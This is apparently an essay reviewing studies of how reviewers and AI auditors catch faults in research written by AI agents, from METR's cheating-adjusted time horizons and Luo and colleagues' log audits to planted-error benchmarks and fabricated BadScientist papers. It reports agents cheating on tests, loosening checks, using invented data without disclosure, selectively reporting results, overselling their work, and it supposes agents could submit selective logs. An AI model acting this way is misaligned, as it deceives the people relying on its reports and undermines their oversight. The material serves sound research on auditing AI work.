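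Cheating can also distort estimates of how much work an agent can do. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. Counting cheated runs as successes can only raise the estimate. The lower figure is about a day and a half of work and the higher is nearly seven working weeks, so someone planning to give the model a month-long research project would reach opposite conclusions from them. METR must have recognized the cheating to calculate both figures, so this too is evidence about what agents do, not about how often people fail to notice.

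### Approval, gameable tests or lack of ability

Greenblatt attributes the problem mainly to how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. A grader that can't distinguish finished work from work that only looks finished will reward both. But the grader could be a person, a model or a test script, and an agent would learn different things from each. Some of the behaviour may also come from agents that aren't good enough at the work to detect their own errors.

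If agents learned to oversell from human approval, they should be best at hiding the errors that people tend to miss. A paper from a multi-week project would then have its worst faults where referees seldom look, and a plausible reason for every choice. The long lists of accomplishments and reassuring check marks that Greenblatt describes look like the product of such training, though an AI grader could also have rewarded them. None of these measurements compares an agent before and after training on human approval, as the study by Wen and colleagues does.

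Training on automatic tests explains the results on impossible coding tasks more directly, since a test script may reward a cheat as much as a solution. It could also explain why Greenblatt's agents avoided testing whole programs end to end and preferred narrow tests that were sure to pass. He guesses that failed tests were associated with low rewards in training. Agents may stop early for a similar reason, if training penalized long runs or cut them off when they exceeded the amount of text a model can handle at once.

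In long research, this explanation predicts faults wherever a script produces the score, such as a benchmark result inflated by leaked answers or a check that the agent loosened until its experiment passed. A referee who saw only the paper could easily believe the result, even though nobody had trained the agent to persuade her. Her chance of catching these faults would depend much more on access to the code than on how persuasively the agent wrote.

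An agent that lacks ability may sincerely report a mistaken result. Greenblatt thinks this explains part of what he saw. In one case, an agent relaxed the conditions of a hard problem until the answer had no value, possibly without realizing it. If this explanation is right, errors should appear at the hardest steps of a project, and asking the agent or a copy of it would not reveal them. Better models would make fewer such errors on projects of the same difficulty.

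Lack of ability can't be the whole explanation, because agents often identified the problem when asked. Telling Opus 4.7 not to cheat also reduced its cheating from 45% to 12.5%, even though the tasks were still impossible. But lack of ability could become the larger problem later. One commenter on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argued that agents that had stopped overselling might still produce wrong solutions to hard alignment problems that look right to people and to the agents themselves. Users can see today's overselling on fairly easy tasks, but they might get no warning of these sincere mistakes.

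Developers have commercial reasons to fix faults that customers can identify. Greenblatt thinks there is about a 70% chance that the behaviour he describes will be greatly reduced within a year, on tasks as hard for future models as his were for the models he used, and about a 45% chance that it will almost disappear. He thinks something similar will very likely persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking an answer is not much easier than producing it. Research lasting several weeks includes both kinds of work, so an agent might learn to report reliably whether it ran an experiment but still oversell what the experiment showed.

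## Auditing AI-written papers with and without the code and logs

Greenblatt could read his agents' code, and he still sometimes had to ask them directly to learn what they had left undone. A referee who gets only the finished paper can neither read the code nor question the agents. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) measured how much difference the code and logs make by having an AI auditor judge AI-written papers from the text alone, and then with the code and logs too.

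The papers came from two open-source systems that take a machine-learning project from idea to manuscript. Agent Laboratory works in stages, from reading the literature to writing the report. The AI Scientist v2, from Sakana AI, writes a file of proposed experiments and then explores a tree of variations on them. Luo and colleagues mostly kept each system's default language models but replaced a retired Claude model with OpenAI's o3-mini, so the agents they tested are well behind current ones.

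### Four faults on an invented task

The task was new, so neither system could rely on anything it had seen on the internet. A hidden rule sorted rows of coloured shapes into "accept" and "reject". The rule might require, for example, exactly three triangles, a red symbol in fourth place and an even number of squares. The systems had to devise a method for learning the rule, test the method and write up the results.

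An unsuitable choice of benchmark means testing a method on datasets that don't properly challenge it, such as the easiest ones available. Luo and colleagues asked each system to pick four of twenty datasets, which varied in difficulty and were given random names and listed in random order. Each dataset came with a supposed best score so far, which was higher for easier datasets.

Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets. In 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, it picked the first four on the list, regardless of which datasets they were. The AI Scientist v2 named its datasets in only 350 of 1,000 proposals, and 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels. When it wasn't shown the best scores, that share was 18.0%, about what random choice would give.

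This looks like cherry-picking, but the motive is unclear. An agent trying to beat the previous best score would do better to avoid datasets where that score was already high. The systems also had instructions to justify their choices partly by how well the datasets suited their algorithm's strengths, which is close to an instruction to cherry-pick.

Data leakage occurs when information from the test data gets into a method's training, for example because some test examples are also in the training set. To detect it, Luo and colleagues secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 80% or 70%, and a clearly higher score would suggest that it had access to the test labels.

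They ran each system 20 times and found no such peeking. But the test would miss a mild leak, because a weak method could gain ten points from such a leak and still stay under the limit. Five of Agent Laboratory's 20 methods scored within half a point of 50%, which is what guessing would give.

Scores above the limit led to the discovery that some runs had used partial or invented data. One Agent Laboratory run reached 71% where the limit was 70%, and its code showed that it had used only part of the dataset. Another run had made up data, and the reason recorded in its logs was to speed up training or prototyping. Neither paper mentioned this. The AI Scientist v2 used partial or invented data in five of its 20 runs and reported between 97% and 100% accuracy in four of them. Its papers sometimes left out the data problem too. A referee who knew about the reversed labels would have rejected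 a score of 100%, but in ordinary research nobody knows the highest score a legitimate method could reach.

Misuse of metrics means reporting the measure that flatters a method instead of the one that suits the research question. A spam filter that lets every message through is 95% accurate if only 5% of messages are spam. Luo and colleagues invented two equally reasonable measures for their task. For shape-weighted accuracy, let *c* be the number of different shapes in a sequence. The score is then

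(sum of *c* over correctly classified sequences) / (sum of *c* over all sequences).

Colour-weighted accuracy does the same with colours. The researchers could make either measure lower than the other by mislabelling some of the test sequences with the most shapes or the most colours. A system that chose measures to make its method look good would report only the higher one.

Neither system did this consistently. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten where it was less flattering. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three, it reported only the shape measure, which was the more flattering one, but three runs are too few to show a habit. The AI Scientist v2 reported both measures in 22 of 40 runs and neither in 16, where it used substitutes such as its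 training loss. Replacing the measures this way is careless, and a reader who knew the instructions could see it in the paper.

The last fault is reporting only the best of several results. Machine-learning researchers normally choose between methods using training and validation data, and save the test data for one final check. If they run five methods on the test data and report only the best score, that score is partly due to luck.

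Luo and colleagues took 20 projects from each system and picked five candidate experiments from each project, ranked from best to worst on every score. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the best candidate in training now had the worst test result. A system that ignored test scores would have kept choosing the same candidates.

After the reversal, Agent Laboratory chose the top candidate in 43.5% of trials, down from 78.5%, and the worst in 10%, up from 1%. The AI Scientist v2 changed its choices more, picking the top candidate in 31.5% of trials, down from 82%, and the worst in 49%, up from zero. Each figure comes from 200 trials. The figures show that test results influence which experiment the systems pick, but not how much this inflates the scores in an ordinary paper.

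### Why the best of five looks like the only one

The inflation depends on the size of the test set and the number of attempts. Suppose five methods each have a true accuracy of 70%, with independent errors. On 500 test examples, luck typically moves each score by about two points, so the best of the five will average about 72.4%. The best of twenty will average nearly 74%. With 10,000 test examples, as in this experiment, the best of five gains only about half a point. Many published improvements are no larger than two points, so the bias can matter a lot when the test set is small.

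A reader can't correct for selective reporting without knowing how many methods the agent tried. If one agent runs a single method that scores 72.4%, and another runs five but reports only the one that scored 72.4%, they could submit identical papers in which every number is true. Even an expert, suspicious reviewer would have to give both papers the same verdict. The logs would let the reviewer tell them apart, because the second agent's logs would contain the four experiments its paper leaves out.

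A test score well above the training score is odd and may be a clue that the result was selected. Luo and colleagues told their auditor to look for this gap. But selected results often don't have one, and an agent can also leave out the training score.

Like the selective reporting by scientists that Kamitani and Shirakawa described, this selection doesn't require training on approval. In both systems, a language model scores the candidates during the project with access to the test results. Developers could remove much of the selection by hiding the test results from that model, which would be far easier than retraining an agent to be less persuasive.

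If a referee approves such a paper, her mistake isn't evidence about the effects of RLHF. Much like the reward model that never saw the story, she lacks the material needed to check the work, and she would lack it even if the agent wrote badly.

### What the records added

For the audit, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 examples for each fault, half with the fault and half without. The auditor was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly small and cheap model. In one condition, it received the task description, the paper and a list of rules for detecting one fault, and had to say whether that fault was present. In the other condition, it also received the code and logs.

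Luo and colleagues use "false positive" for a clean paper that the auditor flags, but the false positive rate in the study by Wen and colleagues corresponds to the share of faults missed. The table therefore uses "false alarms" for clean papers flagged and "missed" for faults not caught.

| Fault (2025 version) | Accuracy, paper alone → with records | Faults missed | False alarms on clean papers |
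|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of benchmark | 57.5% → 72.5% | 33% → 13% | 52% → 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% → 80.0% | 53% → 17% | 56% → 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% → 73.5% | 58% → 24% | 44% → 29% |
| Reporting only the best result | 53.5% → 70.0% | 68% → 33% | 25% → 27% |
| Average | 51.4% → 74.0% | 53% → 22% | 44% → 30% |

With the paper alone, the auditor approved 53% of the faulty papers and 56% of the clean ones, so its approval barely changed the odds that a paper was sound. If 40% of all papers had a given fault, 39% of the papers it approved would have it. With the code and logs as well, that share would fall to 17%.

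For selective reporting, the records helped the auditor find faults but didn't make it better at recognizing papers without this fault. It still missed a third of the cases, even though its logs covered every attempted experiment. An error in the prompt may be part of the reason. The version printed in the appendix describes selective reporting at length, but its question is whether the paper involves data leakage. If the auditor received that version, the 70.0% result may be lower than it would have been with a correct prompt.

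The gains are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. (Luo and colleagues give a p-value below 10<sup>−7</sup> for all four faults, which looks too small for the choice of benchmark. With 200 papers in each condition, the same test gives about 0.002.)

The two largest gains came from faults that Luo and colleagues had introduced. Neither system leaked data or clearly manipulated its metrics, so the researchers made examples by altering sound projects. For data leakage, they changed the code so that the training set included the test set, and edited the logs to match. They don't mention changing the AI-written paper. If they left it unchanged, the paper-only auditor had no leakage to find, and its 45.5% is weak evidence of how visible real leakage would be.

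The other two faults occurred naturally. The records added 15 and 16.5 points for these, compared with 34.5 and 24.5 for the induced faults. The smaller gains are a better guide to how much the records would help in judging real AI-written papers, and they are still big enough to matter to a conference deciding whether to ask for the logs.

### The revised figures

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) published a revised version, *The more you automate, the less you see*, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 5 October 2026. The auditor's overall accuracy is now 53.7% from the paper alone and 81.5% with the code and logs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) quote these figures in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*. The figures can't be averages of the values in the 2025 table.

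The revised audit adds a fifth fault, dataset fabrication, defined as the undisclosed use of partial, altered or invented data. Some examples occurred naturally and others were induced. The auditor must also have improved on at least some of the original four faults, because if those results had stayed the same, even a perfect score on the fifth would have raised the average with records only from 74.0% to 79.2%.

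The revised version also gives overall F1 scores, which combine the share of faults an auditor finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The F1 score was 0.42 for the paper alone and 0.81 with the records. Together with the accuracy figures, these scores imply that the paper-only auditor missed roughly two thirds of the faults and raised false alarms on about a quarter of the clean papers. With the records, it missed about a fifth of the faults and wrongly flagged about a sixth of the clean papers. These estimates pool all the examples, so they could be off by a few points.

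Luo and colleagues say the audit did poorly with papers alone because the agents aim for "publishable" results and so write polished accounts that leave out the awkward parts. That may well be true, but the audit doesn't test it. A test would need to compare these papers with papers by people or by a system without that aim. Readers of a badly written paper would also miss a discarded experiment if its author never mentioned it.

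They recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code with any research that an AI system carried out on its own. The case for this is strong, but an auditor like theirs should not make the decisions, because it checks for one fault at a time and the false alarms add up. At the 2025 false-alarm rates, if the four checks made their mistakes independently, about 77% of clean papers would be flagged at least once, even with the logs and code. The lower rates in the revised version would help, but a person would still have to investigate many accusations.

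Luo and colleagues also told the auditor which fault to look for each time. They accept this limit and describe their method as "a rule-guided forensic prompting framework", not a general scientific auditor. Judging by Greenblatt's AI reviewers, an auditor without this hint would probably find less. A newer model might well find more, as Anthropic's tests with planted data flaws suggest, but even a better auditor can't find a fault in a paper that contains no sign of it.

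The paper-only result should carry over to human reviewers better than the result with the code and logs, because a person reading only the paper can't see a missing experiment any more than a model can, though she may know enough about the field to distrust a surprising score. With the logs, she might understand a strange decision better than Gemini 2.5 Flash did, or she might give up after a few hundred lines. The audited projects were also small. An agent that worked for three weeks would leave far more to read, and a fault that began in one stage could become visible only in another.

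### People who looked at the records

Some people have audited AI-written research with access to the records, but usually while studying something else. Luo and colleagues read the generated code and logs themselves to find the partial and invented datasets, and they labelled the audit examples by hand. We can't tell from these labels how often a person would have been wrong, because the labels served as the answer key.

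Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) evaluated the original version of Sakana's AI Scientist. According to Liu and colleagues, five of the twelve experiments it proposed failed because of coding errors, and four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained incorrect or invented numbers. The system also presented established techniques as new, and some of its manuscripts had unfinished sections or missing figures.

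Only the runs themselves could have revealed the failed experiments, since a reader of the seven manuscripts would have no reason to suspect five other attempts. Liu and colleagues don't describe how Beel and his coauthors found the wrong numbers. A careful reader might catch the ones that contradict other numbers in the same paper, but finding the rest would normally require the records or a rerun.

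Four in seven is a rough error rate for papers, because with only seven manuscripts, the true rate for this system could be anywhere from about 20% to 90%. The system was also an early one, and its manuscripts had visible gaps, so a referee would probably have rejected several of them for other reasons. Beel and his coauthors didn't measure how many of the wrong numbers a referee would have missed.

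Peer reviewers also judge AI-written papers, but generally without checking the code and logs. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* that a manuscript by The AI Scientist passed the first round of review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. This shows that an agent can write a paper that reviewers accept, but without an audit of the underlying work, we can't tell whether the reviewers judged it correctly.

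Other teams have released the material such an audit needs. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes an attempt to take research ideas to publication with as little human help as possible. Six agents handled planning and evaluation, and Claude Code did the programming and writing. The team published all its prompts and outputs. Outsiders could give the resulting papers to two sets of referees, one with these files and one without, and compare what they found. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison with human referees, for these papers or any others.

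An audit can be inconclusive even when the auditor has the code. For the *Code Audit Report* (2025) from Agents4Science, a conference on research with AI systems as authors and reviewers, the AI programming agent Claude Code inspected the files submitted with one paper. It found working code but no results, because the authors had stored those on another site, and it rated the submission as high risk. The complaint about missing results was fair, but the auditor also raised serious doubts because the code called models named "gpt-5" and "o3", which it judged not to exist. OpenAI had released GPT-5 two months earlier, and a person reading the report could have dismissed this false alarm in seconds.

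BadScientist is a system that writes fabricated research papers without running any experiments. According to Liu and colleagues, AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of its papers in some tests. Some reviewers raised concerns about a paper's integrity and still scored it high enough for acceptance. Counting the faults a reviewer mentions would overrate such reviews, so an audit should record whether the reviewer changed its verdict as well as whether it noticed the problem.

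Whether logs are complete also depends on who keeps them. In these experiments, the logs came from software that the researchers controlled, and neither system had a reason to tamper with them. If conferences start to require logs, an agent or its owner could run the unsuccessful experiments elsewhere and submit only the files from the last one, which would make the logs as selective as the paper. A lab that runs its own agents can prevent this by recording everything with software the agents don't control, but an outside referee can't.

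## How many planted errors reviewers find in whole papers

Luo and colleagues could score their auditor because they knew which faults each project contained. An easier way to know the faults is to plant errors in a finished paper before sending it to reviewers. The BMJ, a general medical journal, did this with human reviewers in the 1990s, and several groups have recently done it with AI reviewers. Because people wrote the papers, these experiments measure how well reviewers find errors, not how often research agents make them.

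### Human reviewers at a medical journal

Fiona Godlee of the BMJ and two colleagues took a paper that the journal was about to publish, inserted eight errors and sent it to 420 potential reviewers, of whom 221 replied. Smith (1997), in *Peer review*, reported that the median reviewer spotted two errors. Nobody spotted more than five, and 16% spotted none.

The same journal later ran a larger trial, reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008). Each of 607 reviewers was sent three papers, and every paper contained nine major and five minor errors. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. According to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, untrained reviewers spent an average of 109 minutes per paper and those with some training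 spent 117, while the evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues had ten minutes to check programs.

These reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study. Some found the published originals, then either assumed that the papers must be good or realized that errors had been added and looked harder. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) add in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, an earlier report on the same trial, that some reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough errors to justify rejecting the paper. The detection rate of about 30% therefore counts only the errors that reviewers wrote down, and they might have found more if asked for a complete list.

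The overview *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that reviewers across controlled trials found a similar share of the inserted errors or weaknesses, between a quarter and a third, and that training helped little.

A paper's result can also affect how hard reviewers look for errors. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from an association of science editors, describes a trial in which 210 reviewers received one of two versions of a paper that differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and were more likely to recommend the positive one for publication. An AI agent that leans towards positive findings might therefore get an easier review even if it hides nothing.

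*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest recent study of human reviewers, but its papers contained no planted errors. In it, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. On a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, against 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. This shows that a current AI reviewer's comments can be at least as good as a specialist's. The share of faults that either found is unknown, because nobody knows how many the papers had. The scientists also saw AI reviewers lose track of material spread across long papers and supplementary files, which would be a larger handicap on a project lasting weeks.

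### AI reviewers on planted errors

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, ten in each. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 59, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 42, and Reviewer3, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. All the systems together caught 93.

The seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the details of its preregistration (a public plan made before the data came in) and the statement that it reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without that statement, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the one that worked. A careful reviewer would ask about this, but none of the systems did. The selective reporting that Luo and colleagues could see only in the logs leaves the same kind of gap in a paper.

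These rates depend heavily on how hard the planted errors are to find. Models found Litvak's first set too easily, so he discarded it and wrote subtler errors, partly by deleting text. If he had kept the first set, the same systems would have looked nearly perfect. GPT-5.5's 71% detection rate is useful for comparing it with other systems on the same errors, but it doesn't measure how well GPT-5.5 detects errors in general.

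A reader would also have to sort through many comments to benefit. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about seven for every planted error it caught. Many of the other comments may describe real problems in the original papers, but Litvak didn't check them, so his results don't measure false alarms. The eleven systems in his ranking made about 3,600 comments in total, and pooling the systems raises the detection rate to 93% only if somebody can tell which of those comments matter.

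*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same top rate, 71.6% of planted errors caught, for papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. GPT-5.5 reached that rate inside OpenAIReview, a program that reads a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of its definitions, equations and claims. When GPT-5.5 read the whole paper in one pass, it caught 59.8%. The program helped most with faulty reasoning, where detection rose from 36.8% to 68.4%. Such errors can depend on statements many pages apart, so this is some evidence that better software can offset part of the difficulty that length adds.

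Six models running inside OpenAIReview together caught 83.3% of the planted errors. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that different models detect different errors, and Litvak concludes the same from his pooled result. Both are right that a second model helps, but the models also tend to miss the same errors. If the six had missed errors independently, they would together have caught more than 99%, based on their individual rates. If the eleven systems tested on Litvak's papers had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, yet they all missed seven out of 100.

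Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, break detection down by the type and subtlety of the error. They planted 177 errors in 15 recent astrophysics preprints and 180 in 15 recent machine learning preprints. The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics, or general matters such as a contradiction between the methods and the results. They tested twelve reviewers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Code (with permission to run code and download papers) and their own system, Skepthical. Skepthical uses several models and must check claims by consulting the cited papers, running code or using algebra software.

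| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 47% / 53% | 80% / 91% | 74% / 78% | 82% / 84% | 71% / 77% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 18% / 58% | 80% / 91% | 76% / 91% | 73% / 84% | 61% / 81% |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 27% / 60% | 91% / 87% | 71% / 71% | 56% / 76% | 61% / 73% |
| Claude Code, one-sentence instruction | 9% / 16% | 42% / 42% | 19% / 24% | 44% / 56% | 29% / 34% |

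*In each cell, the first figure is for astrophysics and the second for machine learning.*

The detection rate for each type of error is based on about 45 errors, so ten-point differences between systems often mean little. The low rates for citation errors in astrophysics are more informative. A reviewer can often check a sum using only the paper, but to check a value attributed to an earlier study, it has to open that study or remember it. The models seem to know the machine-learning literature better than the astrophysics literature. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited astrophysics papers but never did, whereas Skepthical could not download them.

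The AI reviewer's instructions mattered as much as its tools. When the researchers gave Claude Code a one-sentence request for a referee report, it read the paper and replied. With detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 scripts on the astrophysics papers and found about twice as many errors. A lab that knows only that "an AI reviewer" checked a paper therefore has very little idea how likely that reviewer was to find an error.

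Zubeldia and colleagues also made subtle, clear and blatant versions of each type of error. Detection usually rose with the level, but Skepthical and the detailed versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Code still found between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors. Most subtle errors were small, such as a typo, a change in the second decimal place or a wrong sign on a minor term. A blatant error might be an abstract that contradicts the rest of the paper, or percentages that add up to more than 100. Because errors mostly get both larger and easier to see from one level to the next, the levels don't isolate decisive errors that look like ordinary choices, which matter most for long research.

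The benchmark also leaves out missing controls and inadequate experiments because they are much harder to score. None of its papers is longer than 20 pages. A panel of models decided whether each review identified each error, and a person checked those decisions for only one paper.

### Errors that reviewers have already let through

An AI checker can also search published papers for errors that nobody planted. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues built one from GPT-5 (*To Err Is Human*, 2025). One copy of the model lists objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, faulty calculations and tables that disagree with the text, and a second copy tries to remove false alarms. They ran it on 2,500 machine-learning papers from the conferences ICLR and NeurIPS and the journal TMLR. It flagged an average of 3.8 mistakes per paper from NeurIPS 2021 and 5.9 per paper from NeurIPS 2025.

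Bianchi and colleagues examined 316 flags in 60 papers themselves and confirmed that 263 (83%) were real errors. The false alarms mostly came from unusual notation or from software that misread the file, for instance by dropping a square root. The team chose the 60 papers from those with at least one flag that the checker rated potentially substantive, so the 83% may not hold for all 2,500 papers.

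The checker also misses errors. When Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, it found 60%. Together, the two rates give a rough estimate of the real number:

errors per paper ≈ flags per paper × share of flags confirmed / detection rate.

This gives about eight errors per paper for 2025 (5.9 × 0.83 / 0.60) and about five for 2021. These estimates assume the checker finds natural errors as easily as planted ones, and equally easily in both years. If newer papers contain more of the formulas it is good at checking, flags could rise even if the number of errors stayed the same. Longer appendices don't explain the increase, because it also appeared when the checker read only the first ten pages of each paper.

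The number of flags also doesn't show how many papers are wrong, because most of the mistakes were minor. The human checkers called 86 of the 263 substantive, meaning they could change some results, alter how a reader interprets them or confuse a typical reader. The AI checker called 76 substantive, and 62 were on both lists. At least a few mistakes were decisive, such as an invalid step in a 2020 ICLR paper on optimal control that undermined three of its four main theoretical results.

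These numbers also can't measure how badly peer review works, because a published paper with five errors could have been submitted with ten, of which reviewers caught half, or with five, of which they caught none. The study shows that reviewers at leading venues regularly approve papers with errors that a program costing less than 50 cents per paper can find. It doesn't compare papers by people with papers by AI, so it gives no reason to blame the increase on AI writing. And because the checker reads only the paper and is instructed to ignore experimental design choices, the count leaves out some of the faults that would most worry a reviewer of agent work.

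### Fabricated papers and AI reviewers

All these experiments use papers written in good faith, and either add errors or look for ones already there. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, came closest to testing papers written to convince reviewers. AI reviewers accepted their fabricated papers up to 82% of the time. GPT-5 wrote the papers, with instructions to present the invented results as convincingly as possible, and three older OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) scored them. Jiang and colleagues used 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025 to set two pass marks. One let through about the same share of papers as the conference had accepted, and the other was the score above which a paper had at least a 50% chance of being accepted by human reviewers.

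All of these papers deserved rejection, so the acceptance rate is also the false positive rate. But the 82% acceptance rate is the highest of several results, and the reviewers were AI models that read each paper once and couldn't run anything. The writing model knew nothing about the reviewers and never received their scores. The experiment therefore shows that invented data can get past these reviewers even when the writing model isn't trained on their approval, but it can't show what such training would do.

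Telling the reviewers to look for fabrication hardly helped, and their ability to identify it was barely better than chance.

Adding more reviewers wouldn't necessarily fix this. Jiang and colleagues prove that, if reviewers' random errors are independent, the chance that a panel of *M* reviewers reaches a different verdict from the one its long-run average score would give is at most

exp(−*M*γ² / (2σ² + ⅔(*b* − *a*)γ)).

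Here γ is the distance between that average and the pass mark, σ² is the random variation in one reviewer's score, and *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest possible scores. The bound shrinks quickly as the panel grows. But the long-run average reflects only these reviewers' tendencies, so if they tend to like a fabricated paper, a larger panel will approve it more reliably. Model reviewers often share such tendencies. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine model judges whose errors coincided so often that the panel was worth about two independent votes.

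### Why a detection rate is not a false positive rate

In Wen and colleagues' programming task, reviewers approved about 30% of the wrong programs a model wrote before RLHF and 48% of those it wrote after. GPT-5.5 missed 29% of Litvak's planted errors in psychology papers. That 29% is the share of single errors the reviewer didn't mention, while the programming figures are shares of whole outputs that reviewers approved. The similar percentages therefore don't show that GPT-5.5 reviews psychology papers about as well as people review programs from a model before RLHF.

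The 2004 report from the BMJ trial gives both kinds of measurement for the same reviewers. Some had been trained before they saw the second paper.

| Reviewers of the second paper | Major errors found, of nine | Detection rate | Did not recommend rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 24% | 24% |
| One-day workshop | 2.96 | 33% | 16% |
| Self-taught package | 3.14 | 35% | 8% |

The untrained reviewers missed 76% of the major errors, but 76% of the reviewers still recommended rejection, which Schroter and colleagues considered the right verdict on such poor papers. The false positive rate, meaning the share of reviewers who wrongly approved a paper, was therefore at most 24%. It was probably lower, because some reviewers who didn't recommend rejection asked for major revisions. Using the share of missed errors as the false positive rate would overestimate it by a factor of three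 or more.

The reviewers did so well on the verdict because each paper had nine major errors. A reviewer with a 24% chance of noticing each error, independently of the rest, has about a 91% chance of noticing at least one. If she rejected only papers in which she found an error, she would approve a paper with a single, equally hard-to-notice error 76% of the time. Her false positive rate therefore depends on how many serious errors a paper has, as well as on her skill at finding them.

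Even this calculation is a little generous, because misses tend to cluster in the same reviewers. If every reviewer in Godlee's experiment had had a 25% chance of spotting each of the eight errors, about 10% would have spotted none, but 16% spotted none. Some reviewers may have been less careful or known less about the methods than others.

Finding an error also doesn't always lead a reviewer to reject the paper. Schroter and colleagues report that reviewers most often caught biased randomization, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had identified this error, but so had some of those who didn't reject it. AI reviewers, by contrast, comment heavily on good papers as well as weak ones. Nguyen and colleagues found that OpenAIReview, using GPT-5.5, made an average of about 16 comments on highly rated or highly cited papers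 and 22 on weak ones. The weak papers usually got more comments, but rejecting every paper with at least a dozen would also reject most of the good ones.

The BMJ trial also doesn't measure how often these reviewers would have approved sound papers, because every paper in it deserved rejection. A reviewer who rejected everything would have had a perfect record. Training may have made reviewers harsher as well as more observant. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by including correct outputs.

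Zubeldia and colleagues did include clean copies, but they report the share of comments on them that were false alarms, not the share of clean papers a reviewer would reject. For most systems, fewer than 10% of these comments were false alarms. Claims of mathematical errors were much less reliable. Across the leading systems combined, 30% of such claims in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning were false.

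Among the whole-paper results, only the acceptance rate for fabricated papers and the BMJ reviewers' recommendations can be compared with the ten-minute rates. They range from under 24% to 82%, and the spread depends more on who reviewed the papers and how bad the papers were than on their length. None of these studies compared papers written by a model before and after it was trained on approval.

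### Errors that have already survived a check

Reviewers probably catch a larger share of planted errors than they would of the errors in an agent's own work. Before a real paper is submitted, its author has checked it, and often colleagues or an AI checker have too, so most of the easily noticed errors are gone. Experimenters add planted errors after this checking, so the easy ones are still there.

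Litvak's data suggest how large this effect could be. Running the same model on the same papers three times turned up no additional errors. If an agent had made Litvak's 100 errors itself, checked its drafts with GPT-5.5 and corrected everything GPT-5.5 found, 29 errors would remain. A reviewer who then ran GPT-5.5 on the finished papers would find almost none of them, even though GPT-5.5 caught 71% of the original errors. The other systems together would find 22 of the 29 and miss seven. This requires no training, only that the agent and its reviewer use the same checker.

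A planted error also tends to contradict the rest of the paper, for instance when somebody changes a number in the abstract but not in the results. An error made early in a project usually leaves no such contradiction for reviewers to notice.

Some planted errors may be harder to find than natural ones. Litvak rewrote his until the models struggled to find them, and he acknowledges that nobody knows how closely they resemble the errors in real papers. For human reviewers, however, the little evidence available suggests that they find a smaller share of natural faults than of planted ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomized trials. That is slightly below the usual range for planted errors, but the reviewers may have thought reporting deficiencies less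 worth mentioning than major methodological errors.

Another approach is to use errors that authors have admitted. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) describes one such collection, SPOT, with 91 acknowledged errors from 83 papers. These errors got past their authors, which makes them more realistic than planted ones. But somebody eventually noticed each of them, so the collection still leaves out errors that nobody has found.

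An experimenter studying research agents could plant the fault earlier, in the code or data, before the agent starts. The agent would then run the whole project and write the paper, and reviewers would get either that paper or one from an identical project without the fault. The error would run through the results as a natural one does, and the experimenter would still know which papers contained it. If she asked reviewers for a verdict as well as a list of problems, she could measure a detection rate and a false positive rate on the same work.

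## Expert verdicts once the research has been carried out

The planted-error studies used papers that people had written. Studying how experts judge an agent's own research requires a finished project and a judge who knows the question well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. They then asked the original authors to grade the agent's answers as conference submissions.

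They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had already spent months on the question. Bowkis and colleagues had suggested a similar test using recently solved problems.

### Two questions and six days

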